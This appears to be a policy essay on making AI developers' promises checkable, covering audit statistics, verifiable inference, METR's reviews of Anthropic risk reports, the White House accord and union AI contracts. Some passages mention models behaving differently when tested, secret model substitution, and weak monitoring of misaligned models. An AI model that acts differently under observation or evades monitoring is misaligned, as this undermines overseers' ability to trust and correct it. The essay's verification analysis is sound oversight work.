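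The applicant can therefore estimate p from what the lender would gain by cheating, who would notice, and what the consequences would be. This doesn't require judging anyone's character. Some firms keep promises they would gain by breaking, but an outsider can rarely tell which firms do.

### Users, developers and regulators

These calculations treat the chance of detection as given, but someone has to do the work of detection. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi and colleagues, 2024) models three populations: users, developers and regulators. Users either trust an AI system and adopt it, or stay away and get nothing. Developers make either a safe product, which costs more, or an unsafe one. Regulators either pay to police developers effectively or do not.

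The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy others who are doing better, so successful strategies spread without anyone having to work out the best one. The following payoffs are invented and apply when the user adopts the system. The developer earns 5, safety costs it 3, and an effective regulator fines unsafe developers 10. Regulators get 4 in funding, and effective regulation costs them 1.

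| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Effective | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe | Lax | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Effective | −6 | −5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Lax | −6 | 5 | 4 |

A lax regulator's payoff is always 1 higher than an effective one's, so lax regulation spreads. Unsafe development then gives developers a payoff of 5 instead of 2, so it spreads too, and users eventually stop adopting AI systems. Alalawi and colleagues therefore conclude that regulators need an incentive to regulate effectively.

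One incentive for regulators is a bonus for catching unsafe developers. With a bonus of 5, regulators do better by being effective when more than 20% of developers are unsafe. As before, developers do better by being safe when more than 30% of regulators are effective. The incentives balance when 20% of developers are unsafe, which gives users an 80% chance of a safe product, just above the 75% they need. With a bonus of only 3, a third of developers would be unsafe at the balance point, and users would do better not to use the product. This fits the paper's finding that some safe development and some trust evolve if the system isn't too risky for users. Unsafe development never quite disappears because regulators who depend on the bonus have little reason to look for unsafe developers once they are rare.

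Alalawi and colleagues also let users adopt a system only if its regulator is effective. A lax regulator then gets nothing and an effective one gets 3, so effective regulation spreads. Developers then act safely because the fine of 10 is larger than the 3 they would save by being unsafe. The arrangement works in this example as long as effective regulation costs less than the 4 in funding, and in the paper it also depends on regulation not being too expensive.

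Users can only do this if they know how good the regulator is. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported in August that the American government had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Users cannot base their trust on the quality of undisclosed tests. The mechanism also works only if the users are the people at risk. When a bank adopts a lending model, many of the model's mistakes harm applicants, so the bank may be content to keep using a badly regulated model.

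### Journalists, spot checks and simulated players

*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), one of several extensions of *Trust AI Regulation?*, adds commentators who investigate developers or regulators and make recommendations that users can follow. The paper describes this as a kind of "soft" regulation that could partly substitute for official rules where none exist, and concludes that much depends on the costs and incentives of producing high-quality commentary.

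How accurate commentary has to be depends on how many developers in the industry are safe. Suppose a reviewer is equally accurate for safe and unsafe developers, and a user follows a recommendation only when they are more than 75% confident that the developer is safe. If half of all developers are safe, the reviewer has to be right more than 75% of the time. If only 30% are safe, the reviewer has to be right more than 87.5% of the time, because more of the recommendations are wrong at any given level of accuracy. Reviewers therefore have to be most accurate in industries where unsafe developers are most common, and where companies presumably also have the most to hide.

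*Trust or Check?* (2026) models users and a developer in a repeated game and measures trust by how rarely users monitor the developer, so the cost of checking matters. Suppose the applicant from the earlier example can check, at a cost of 0.4, whether the lender is keeping its promise before she shares anything. If the chance that it is keeping the promise is only 50%, she would lose 2 on average by sharing without checking, but gain 0.6 by checking first. At 95%, she should not check, because checking would avoid an expected loss of only 0.3, which is less than it costs. *Trust or Check?* finds that lower monitoring costs help users match their trust to the facts and give developers reason to behave well. Otherwise, the incentives on both sides let companies shift more and more risk onto their users.

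In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play the users, developers and regulators. They trusted less and defected more than the equations predicted, though the results varied between models. Conditional trust, which had solved the problem in the equations, seemed to promote defection. One possible reason is that when few users adopt anything, spending on safety and regulation brings no return. With the payoffs above, safe development isn't worthwhile for developers if fewer than 30% of users adopt, even if every regulator is effective.

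That reversal is a good reason not to base a policy directly on any of these simulations. The payoffs are assumptions, and small changes in them determine whether users adopt or abandon a system. Language models may also imitate how their training text portrays regulators and companies rather than how a compliance department behaves. The simulations are more useful for finding the conditions a policy depends on, such as regulators having a reason to do their job. A government could then look for those conditions in the market it wants to regulate.

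### Ways to make a promise binding

Detection deters a developer only if a penalty follows, and a party that can't bind itself may lose a deal that both sides want. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish commitments by whether one party makes them alone (unilateral) or several make them together (multilateral), and by whether they depend on what others do. In the lending case they could look like this:

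| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | A lender caps its approval gap at 0.05 | A lender caps its gap at 0.05 for as long as its largest rival does |
| **Multilateral** | Several lenders sign a pledge never to exceed 0.05 | A lender accepts a cap, an advocacy group drops its lawsuit, and each is released if the other breaks the deal |

Conditional commitments protect a developer that fears losing business to less scrupulous rivals. They also give it an excuse to stop complying if it can argue that someone else stopped first.

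Reputation is the easiest basis for a commitment. If a lender earns 1 a year from clients who trust it and values each year's money at 90% of the previous year's, its future business with them is worth 9. If it would lose all that business when caught breaking a promise, breaking the promise to save 3 isn't worth the risk once the chance of detection reaches a third. If the lender values each year's money at only 75% of the previous year's, its future business is worth 3, and only certain detection would deter it. Reputation is therefore weak protection against a company that is short of cash or about to leave the market. It also does little for loan applicants, who have little business to withdraw.

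The developer can also delegate a decision to someone who doesn't share its temptation. For example, a lender could give an outside trustee sole power to change the approval cut-off. Contracts let a court impose the penalty, if the other side can afford to sue and can prove the breach. Hardware can sometimes prevent the breach. Some chips can sign a statement of which program they have loaded, and a lender could allow only the approved version to run. Its applicants would then have to trust the maker of the chip and whoever controls the approvals.

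Better commitment devices can do harm, because they make threats credible as well as promises. Suppose a campaigner can irrevocably commit to doing 5 units of damage to a developer, losing 1 unit in the process, unless the developer hands over 4. The developer gives in, and ends up 4 units worse off than if the campaigner had been unable to commit. A contract needs both signatures, and the developer would not sign one that left it worse off than no contract. Tools for mutual contracts are therefore more likely to favour cooperation over coercion than tools that let one party bind itself alone.

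This protection has gaps. A party can make a threat before offering the contract, as the Pentagon did when it set Anthropic a deadline. A signature then shows only that the other party preferred signing to having the threat carried out. Contracts can also harm people who don't sign them. A law that supported mutual commitments would need rules against duress and some protection for outsiders.

### Measuring an approval gap

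An agreed fairness limit is easier to check than most promises because it is a number. Say a Fairness Debt Contract caps the approval gap at 0.05. An auditor takes a sample of decisions from each group and compares the approval rates, but chance alone will make the sample gap differ from the true one. With approval rates near one half, the number of cases needed from each group to measure the gap to within 0.02 at 95% confidence is

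n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96/0.02)² ≈ 4,800.

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no decision with even odds, the 2 is there because both groups' rates are uncertain, and 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Measuring to within 0.01 takes four times as many cases, about 19,200 per group. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, collecting 4,800 of its cases means waiting for 480,000 applications. (With unlimited cases from the larger group, 2,400 from the small one would do.)

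The sample size also determines how likely an auditor is to catch a cheat. Suppose the auditor reports a breach only when the whole 95% interval lies above the limit of 0.05. The chances of a report are then roughly:

| Cases per group | True gap 0.06 | True gap 0.07 | True gap 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7% | 14% | 61% |
| 4,800 | 16% | 50% | Over 99% |
| 19,200 | 50% | 98% | Over 99% |

The lender with s = 3 and f = 10 will stay honest only if the chance of detection is at least 30%. An audit of 1,000 cases would stop it from doubling the permitted gap, but if letting the gap drift to 0.07 also saved it 3, the audit wouldn't prevent that. Deterring the smaller breach would take about 2,600 cases per group. The auditor could instead report a breach whenever the measured gap is above 0.05, but then a lender whose true gap was exactly 0.05 would fail half the time.

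Repeating an audit makes it more likely to catch a violation, but also more likely to wrongly flag a lender that complies. Twelve monthly audits of 1,000 fresh cases per group would have an 84% chance of detecting a gap of 0.07 at least once, and a 26% chance of flagging a lender exactly at the limit at least once. Pooling the year's cases into one test would raise the first figure to 87% and lower the second to 2.5%, but applicants would have to wait a year for the result. A contract should fix the testing schedule in advance, since each side will otherwise prefer whichever test suits it.

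Auditors also need to know which group each person belongs to. Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally may not ask about race, so analysts often estimate it from names and addresses. If the two groups are equal in size and 20% of the labels in each are wrong, a true gap of 0.10 looks like 0.06, and adding more cases does not correct the error.

### Proving fairness without revealing the model

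A conventional audit requires the developer to let an auditor read the code, query the model or examine its past decisions. A developer may refuse for fear that its secrets will leak. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic alternative, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A standard illustration involves two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who suspects they are identical. The friend hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly. A guesser would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so the friend soon believes that the balls differ, but he never learns which is red.

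A proof about a lending model could work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model that in practice would not match any altered version.
2. The auditor supplies test applications that the developer had not seen before committing.
3. The developer runs the model on them, calculates the approval gap, and produces a proof that the committed model gave a gap below 0.05.
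4. Anyone can check the proof against the published code, without seeing the model.

The order matters because a developer that saw the test applications first could tune the model to pass. Even a perfect proof shows only that the calculation was done correctly. It can't show that the test applications resemble real ones, that their group labels are correct, or that approval rates were the right thing to compare.

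The other difficulty is the amount of computation, since the developer has to translate every step of the model's arithmetic into a form that the proof can cover. This is hardest for large language models. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a particular response came from it. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the overhead is 70 to 95 times. No company would accept that for every answer. A model that scores loan applications is usually far smaller than a chatbot, so computation should be less of an obstacle there.

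### When the audited model isn't the one in use

FlashProve addresses the possibility that one model passes an audit and a different one makes the decisions. It doesn't test fairness. Anthropic's example is a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. The change may also have an innocent cause, such as a routine update. A system can also behave differently when it detects a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

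Spot checks make proofs more affordable. A lender could commit to its model, make its decisions as usual, and prove only those that an auditor later picks at random. The lender must not know beforehand which ones will be picked. Proving one decision in 1,000 at 95 times the normal cost would add less than 10% to the computing bill. If the lender had used another model for 5% of its decisions, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it had done so for 1%, the chance would be only 45%.

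Methods that need less computation have other limitations. Hagemann and colleagues (2025) developed TOPLOC, which stores a compact fingerprint of a model's internal calculations as it answers. In their tests, it detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms, and checking an answer could be up to 100 times faster than producing it. However, the checker has to run the claimed model to compare fingerprints, so the method works for an auditor with access to the model, or for anyone if the model can be downloaded, but not for an applicant assessed by a secret model.

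*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes two protocols for services that already hide users' prompts from the company running the model. The protocols use this privacy to verify the computation as well, with different levels of protection. Privacy could plausibly help because a provider that can't read queries has trouble treating test queries differently.

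None of these methods covers what the lender does outside the model. A lender could run the approved model and then apply a stricter cut-off in some neighbourhoods, or let loan officers overrule it mainly in one direction. It could also advertise less to one group, which approval rates would not show. The commitment should cover every step from application to decision as far as possible, and an auditor should compare test results with the decisions applicants received.

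### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside checks on the largest AI developers mostly concern catastrophic risk, which has no agreed measure like an approval gap. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science can't yet support. Companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such benchmarks.

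Anthropic publishes risk reports on how dangerous it believes its models are, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of them. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate. A survey of how people used the model had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. The review was useful because readers would otherwise have had little reason to doubt the survey.

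In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was again that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied, so anyone who read only that version would probably have been too reassured.

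This review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during its checks. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers can't tell whether the veto affected what the reviewers chose to write.

The terms then improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Under the new terms, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted information. METR published two documents under these terms in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)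 agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of giving an outside reviewer access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and outsiders can't tell whether they would have reached a different conclusion from it. Giving the reviewer more access therefore still leaves outsiders relying on trust, though much of it is now trust in METR rather than in Anthropic.

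Whether METR deserves trust is disputed. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests can go wrong, hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But METR described the evidence as inadequate in its reviews, which a captured reviewer would hardly have done, and this partly answers the complaint about closeness. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't end its supervisor's access when it dislikes the findings.

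### Auditors under the White House accord

More developers will soon have outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) says it amounts to continued self-regulation.

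The accord at first had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to some in December with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had found anything.

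This voluntary accord is a modest start by the s/f test. Auditors may raise the chance of detecting a breach, but there is no legal penalty for one, so the remaining deterrents are embarrassment and the possibility that the government will impose stricter rules. The companies' records on an earlier set of voluntary White House commitments, from 2023, were very uneven, which suggests that embarrassment deters some of them much more than others. The task force may yet ask for more. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had 120 days to answer hard questions about AI policy and had commissioned a report on risks that include model control and accountability.

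The choice of auditor is probably the accord's weakest point, since each company hires its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied a similar arrangement for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI audits involve more judgement than smokestack readings, which if anything leaves auditors more room to please the client.

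The terms of these checks differ considerably:

| Check | Who chose the checker | What the checker saw | What the checker could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstart's monitor | The company and two advocacy groups, in a signed agreement | The model and its data | Public reports on its findings and the final disagreement |
| METR's October review | Anthropic | The internal version of one risk report | Whatever Anthropic did not veto or redact |
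| METR's November reviews | Anthropic | That report and extensive other private data | Its main conclusions, and the fact that Anthropic had redacted evidence |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | No minimum in the dated commitments | No minimum in the dated commitments |

The Upstart arrangement ranks best on choice because people acting for the borrowers had a say in who checked the model. But Upstart could still reject the monitor's accuracy standard. In the other three rows, the people a model affects have no formal role. They can read what the checker publishes and perhaps use it in court, and they can complain or campaign, though with little help from federal regulators.

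A contract could give applicants more assurance by attaching a consequence to the measurement. The parties could choose an auditor together, pay the auditor from a fund that neither controls, and agree that the lender must return to its previous model if the whole 95% interval for the approval gap lies above 0.05. With 4,800 cases per group, a lender that let the gap reach 0.07 would face a 50% chance of losing its new model. If that loss cost the lender 10 and the wider gap saved it 3, its expected loss of 5 would exceed the saving. It would then do better to keep its promise, and applicants could rely on the limit without trusting the lender's intentions.

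## Agreements between employers and unions on AI at work

Unlike loan applicants, unionised workers have an organisation that can sign a contract with their employer and enforce it, so workplaces provide some of the best evidence of how people negotiate over AI systems that affect them. The most detailed account is *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026), which describes the 2025 talks on AI between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions. Kaiser is an American non-profit that provides health insurance and medical care to 12.9 million members, and the Alliance represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks in person.

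### Before the talks

Kaiser and its unions set up a formal partnership in 1997, after years of strikes and strong competition. Two of its results mattered a great deal in 2025: an agreement that protects workers against layoffs when Kaiser restructures or introduces new technology, and "unit-based teams", in which a department's frontline workers and managers meet regularly to improve its work. More than 3,500 of these teams are active. But relations weren't always good, and the 2021 contract talks came close to a strike.

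Thomas Kochan of MIT, who had studied the partnership since it began, helped shape the AI talks before he observed them. In autumn 2024 he suggested that the parties form a joint subgroup on AI. He also showed them a framework in which workers have a say in four phases: defining the problem, designing the technology and the work around it, training staff, and supporting people whose jobs change. The parties created the subgroup soon afterwards.

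In February 2025, about 300 union leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders held a joint conference to prepare for bargaining, which each side normally does alone. In workshops that Kochan helped run, some participants feared that AI would take their jobs, while others already used it or wanted to know how they could influence it. The speeches about pay were less promising, because union leaders wanted to recover what their members had lost to inflation and Kaiser's leaders warned of hard times ahead.

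### Interests before demands

Interest-based bargaining starts from each side's underlying needs instead of its opening demands. The facilitators at Kaiser explained it with the example of people who want the same orange. In the usual telling, one wants the juice and the other wants the peel, so both can have what they need.

The same idea can make a deal over AI possible. Suppose a union demands a seat on every technology committee. Its members would gain 5 from the seats and the employer would lose 6, mostly through delays and the risk of leaks, so no payment between the two sides could leave both better off. If the members mainly want to raise problems before the employer buys anything, they might gain 4 from a separate joint body while the employer loses only 2. The parties will find that option only if the union explains why it wants the seats and the employer explains why it objects.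 Both take a risk by explaining. The union, for example, weakens its case for anything more if it admits it would settle for the joint body.

From May to August 2025, 17 union and 17 management representatives met six times, for two or three days each. They spent more than 150 hours on AI, or over 5,000 person-hours if everyone attended throughout, which few small employers could match. Experts told the representatives how other organisations had introduced new technology. Small groups used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to sort their interests and suggest principles, which they then debated and revised.

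Kochan and colleagues sort the interests into four groups:

| Interests | What both sides wanted | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Good care, careful handling of patient data, human contact | Hardly at all |
| Jobs | Less drudgery, and room for human judgement | Whether staff without professional licences could depart from an AI recommendation |
| Innovation | New tools that work | Whether involving workers early causes delays or prevents them |
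| Process | Clear and predictable procedures | Whether Kaiser could list all the AI tools it uses, as the unions asked |

The hardest argument was about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted involvement to start at "inception", when someone first defines a problem and considers how to solve it. Managers agreed that early involvement could help. But some thought it wasn't realistic until Kaiser began planning how to introduce a tool, because Kaiser's regions and units make many technology decisions separately and some of those decisions involve confidential information.

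One manager also warned that ideas and pilot projects come from many sources, so nobody could say exactly when one begins. A contract that promised to involve workers from the start of each project might therefore lead to many grievances, which are formal complaints that workers bring under the contract. The objection is fair, since nobody could check whether the promise had been kept, but it also suits an employer that would rather involve workers later.

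The talks were less open than the method requires. Some managers told the researchers privately that existing joint committees achieved little, and that they doubted a new one on AI would do better. Their reluctance to say this to the whole subgroup slowed its progress. Few of the managers present decided what technology Kaiser buys, so even a fully open discussion would not have revealed the plans of decision-makers who were absent. Some union members wondered who made those decisions.

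### What the agreement requires

The subgroup considered three simpler arrangements. Managers first thought existing procedures were sufficient, but workers' concerns did not reliably come up early under those procedures. Union members asked to join Kaiser's technology committees, but managers objected that these committees handle confidential and financial matters. The third option was to assign AI issues to an existing task force on costs, but its agenda was already full.

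The agreed text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), instead creates a national task force with five labour and five management members. It also gives the unit-based teams training and support so that they can propose uses for new technology, and it commits both sides to principles on care, employees' voice and ethical use. Some of its terms bind Kaiser much more tightly than others:

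| Subject | Key wording | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Task force | The parties "will establish" it within 120 days of ratification | A duty to create a body that discusses and recommends |
| AI that monitors productivity or performance | Kaiser "will inform the union, per local practice" | A duty to give notice, with disputes handled under local contracts |
| Employees' input | It "will be incorporated" at stages that "may include" identifying the problem | A duty to take some input, with no guaranteed stage |
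| Human judgement | AI "shall" complement it, with the ability to intervene "as appropriate" | A principle that doesn't settle who decides what is appropriate |
| Discrimination and bias | It is "essential to avoid" them | A shared aim with no measure or limit |
| Hiring, evaluation and discipline | The task force's topics "may include" them | Permission to discuss |
| Unit-based teams | Local or regional councils "will designate" who supports their innovation work | A duty to assign the job, with no duty to adopt any idea |

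No clause lets workers block a system. The task force can only make recommendations, and the text contains no voting rule for it. If its members split evenly, the labour side might stop a joint recommendation, but Kaiser could still introduce the system. The task force's regular remit covers only projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, although it can agree to review other large ones.

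Workers keep some protection outside these terms. Under the text, discussion at the task force does not replace local notice and bargaining over a system's effects, and the older agreement on layoffs still applies. A union may therefore be able to negotiate over what happens to workers whose jobs a system changes, even though it can't stop the system. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the statement of principles sets no clear, enforceable limits and leaves the most contested topics ambiguous.

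The results will also affect patients and other workers. The Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, a separate group, represents workers who will use many of the same systems, but the parties did not decide whether to include it in the task force. Patients had no representatives in the subgroup, although both sides often spoke on their behalf.

### The fight over pay

Kaiser and the Alliance's unions had settled the AI terms by August 22, while their talks on pay continued. Their contract expired at the end of September before they had agreed on a new one. In early October, Kaiser offered raises of 21.5% over four years, and the unions struck for five days that month.

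On December 15, Kaiser paused national bargaining. In a petition titled *The Alliance will not be divided! It's time for a fair contract!*, the Alliance of Health Care Unions accused Kaiser of walking away and refusing to bargain in good faith. The petition listed pay, staffing and other unresolved issues, but not AI. Early in 2026, a large union of nurses and other clinicians in California and Hawaii went on strike for about a month.

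Kaiser moved the unresolved national issues to local talks, and the local unions reached agreements by March. *Alliance union agreements ratified* (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026), a message from two Kaiser executives to staff on April 16, announced that employees had ratified 52 contracts. The general raise was still 21.5%, and each local contract included the AI terms from August.

There is little evidence that the threat of a strike won the AI terms. Kaiser went through two strikes without increasing its general pay offer, so it was not willing to concede just anything to avoid one. The AI terms were probably much easier for it to accept than higher pay, since they left the final decisions with management.

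The unions also had leverage short of a strike, because a hospital gains little from an AI tool that its nurses and technicians ignore. The subgroup read about frontline resistance to AI at Duke Health, another American hospital system, and union representatives argued that workers would be more open to AI if their own leaders could reassure them. Managers seemed to accept this. If the unions withheld that reassurance, a rollout would be less valuable to Kaiser, and the unions would lose much less than they would in a strike.

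The subgroup was able to build on the long partnership. It modelled its task force on the one that dealt with costs, and the unit-based teams already existed. The agreement on layoffs probably mattered even more. It had already dealt with the question most likely to divide the two sides, so job security came up only briefly in the AI talks. An employer and a union without such an agreement would have to negotiate over layoffs and AI together, which should be considerably harder.

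Kaiser kept the AI terms after months of hostility. This is a good sign but only weak evidence of its commitment, because it had little to gain by dropping them. Its commitment will be tested more if the task force's labour members oppose a system that Kaiser's executives want. By then the partnership may have changed, since the parties agreed only to meet within 90 days of ratification to discuss how to rebuild it.

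Kochan and colleagues argue that traditional bargaining could not have produced this agreement, but one case with no comparison can't establish that. Kochan had also recommended both the method and the framework before the talks began. The team then agreed to observe without advising, though Kochan repeated his presentation once at the parties' request. The team let both parties review a draft and suggest changes. The researchers attended some of the unions' private meetings but none of management's, so they had to infer more about what managers wanted. Their report came out in July 2026, before the parties had put most of the agreement into practice, and the agreement's results are not yet known.

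### Stronger limits elsewhere

Hollywood's unions have negotiated more specific restrictions. Under the contract that ended the 148-day strike by the Writers Guild of America (WGA), a studio can't make a writer use AI or treat AI-generated text as a writer's work (DLA Piper, 2023). The WGA's 2026 contract keeps those protections and also requires companies to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then request a discussion, including about payment.

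The new rule gives writers information but doesn't guarantee them a share of the money. A studio that sells its scripts for training can refuse to pay the writers extra, as long as it has told the union and, if asked, discussed the sale with it. Arbitrators hear claims under the contract, so they could presumably handle a case against a studio that hid a licence.

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, negotiated with producers over synthetic performers, which AI generates from scratch. According to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), producers "do not intend" to put one in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". This is weaker than a ban, but the union also won an arbitration clause, and RedShark News reports that union leaders expect the two provisions to confine synthetic performers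 to a few unusual cases. Their effect will depend largely on what arbitrators accept as significant value and how much they make a studio pay for a breach.

An agreement that bars AI from particular tasks can leave many jobs unprotected. Journalists at the Seattle Times picketed in September even though the company had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. The union objected that copy editors, photographers and others still had no protection, Kaste (2026) reported in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*.

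Some university and college contracts address jobs directly. A toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026) quotes an agreement at Eastern Illinois University that forbids layoffs of union-represented staff "as a direct result" of generative AI. Proving the cause of a layoff is difficult. If a university adopts an AI tutor and lays off staff a year later, it can blame falling enrolment, and both the tutor and enrolment may have contributed.

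Contract terms meant to prevent layoffs caused by technological change may have done little for Canadian telecoms workers. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Is Canadian labour ready for the AI invasion?* reports that Telus has cut 11,000 Canadian jobs and Bell about 8,000 since 2023, despite such terms. The totals don't separate jobs replaced by technology from other cuts. A clause would be stronger if it required the employer to show that a layoff had some other cause, because the employer has most of the evidence.

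The writers' rules on the use of AI followed a long strike, while Kaiser's mostly procedural terms came out of cooperative talks. That fits the theory that leverage determines how much each side gets, but the two industries may also need different kinds of terms. A studio can state fairly precisely that a person must write a script, while a health system that uses hundreds of tools for different purposes may need a procedure more than a list of bans.

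### Employers who refuse

Many employers won't put AI in a contract. Phan Nay (2026) reports in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* that employers across British Columbia have refused unions' requests to do so, including in talks for longshore workers, health-care workers and teachers. Crystal Braunwarth of the BC Federation of Labour said employers argue that nobody knows what AI is yet and that it is changing too fast.

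The faculty union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, a public college, wanted to add AI to the contract's existing terms on technological change and to create a joint committee. It also asked the institute to disclose any AI surveillance and to have a person review AI decisions on hiring and discipline. Chris Hudson, a vice-president of the institute, replied that AI was changing too fast for agreeing on wording to be practical, and pointed to an internal AI council made up of the school's leaders. The union was not persuaded, but AI wasn't among its top priorities, so it dropped the proposals and settled in May.

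Hudson's argument is reasonable for a clause about a particular product, which could be out of date long before the contract expires, but it is much weaker against the union's proposals. A duty to disclose surveillance or to have a person review a dismissal doesn't depend on which model the employer uses. The teachers' union in British Columbia asked only for a committee to discuss AI and, according to its representative, the employer would not discuss the proposal. A committee is an obvious way to deal with a technology that keeps changing, and Kaiser agreed to one.

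A film workers' contract in the same province offers some evidence that wording can last. Braunwarth also works for IATSE Local 891, which represents about 10,000 film and theatre artists and technicians. Its contract defines terms such as machine learning and generative AI, requires employers to consult the union before deploying an AI tool, and protects workers from liability if a tool they were told to use breaches copyright. The language goes back to American contracts from 2023. Braunwarth said it holds up but needs revision.

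In Ontario, an arbitration board rejected an even more modest proposal. The law there sends hospital contract disputes to arbitrators because hospital workers may not strike. The Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes an August 17 award covering 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals. Their union, OPSEU, wanted hospitals to notify it whenever they expected to use AI. The board found this change unnecessary because the contract's article on technological change was already broad enough to cover changes related to AI.

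If the board is right, the union already has some protection, and the award may help it claim notice under the old article. But a tool that summarises patients' notes might not count as a technological change if nobody's job changes much, whereas OPSEU's wording would have covered it. Canadian arbitrators in such cases generally try to reproduce what the two sides would have negotiated freely. This makes them cautious about new clauses, so an arbitrator can treat widespread refusal by employers as a reason to refuse a clause too.

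The Tyee (2025) reported on a proposed addition to British Columbia's labour code that would require employers to consider ways to protect staff and to negotiate measures such as severance pay when they bring in AI. The proposal would not let unions block the tools.

### When American employers have to bargain

The National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private employers in the United States, requires an employer to bargain with its workers' union over wages, hours and working conditions. AI that monitors staff or influences discipline usually counts as a working condition. A decision about what the business sells usually doesn't, but the employer generally still has to bargain over its effects on workers, such as layoffs and retraining. Many AI tools involve both working conditions and business decisions. For example, a hospital that buys software to read scans is choosing how to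 provide its service and also changing its technicians' work.

Existing contracts can narrow an employer's duty to bargain, because many reserve decisions about technology for management. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*, such language lets an employer decide about AI alone, but the employer must still notify the union and discuss the effects. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, advises companies to be prepared to bargain over adopting AI.

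The duty to bargain does not require either side to agree. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can generally put its final offer into effect, and the union can strike or give way. The law therefore delays the employer from imposing its terms but does not prevent it from doing so. Kaiser went further than the law required when it negotiated over workers' role in choosing and designing technology. A company with a worse relationship with its unions could have declined to discuss that.

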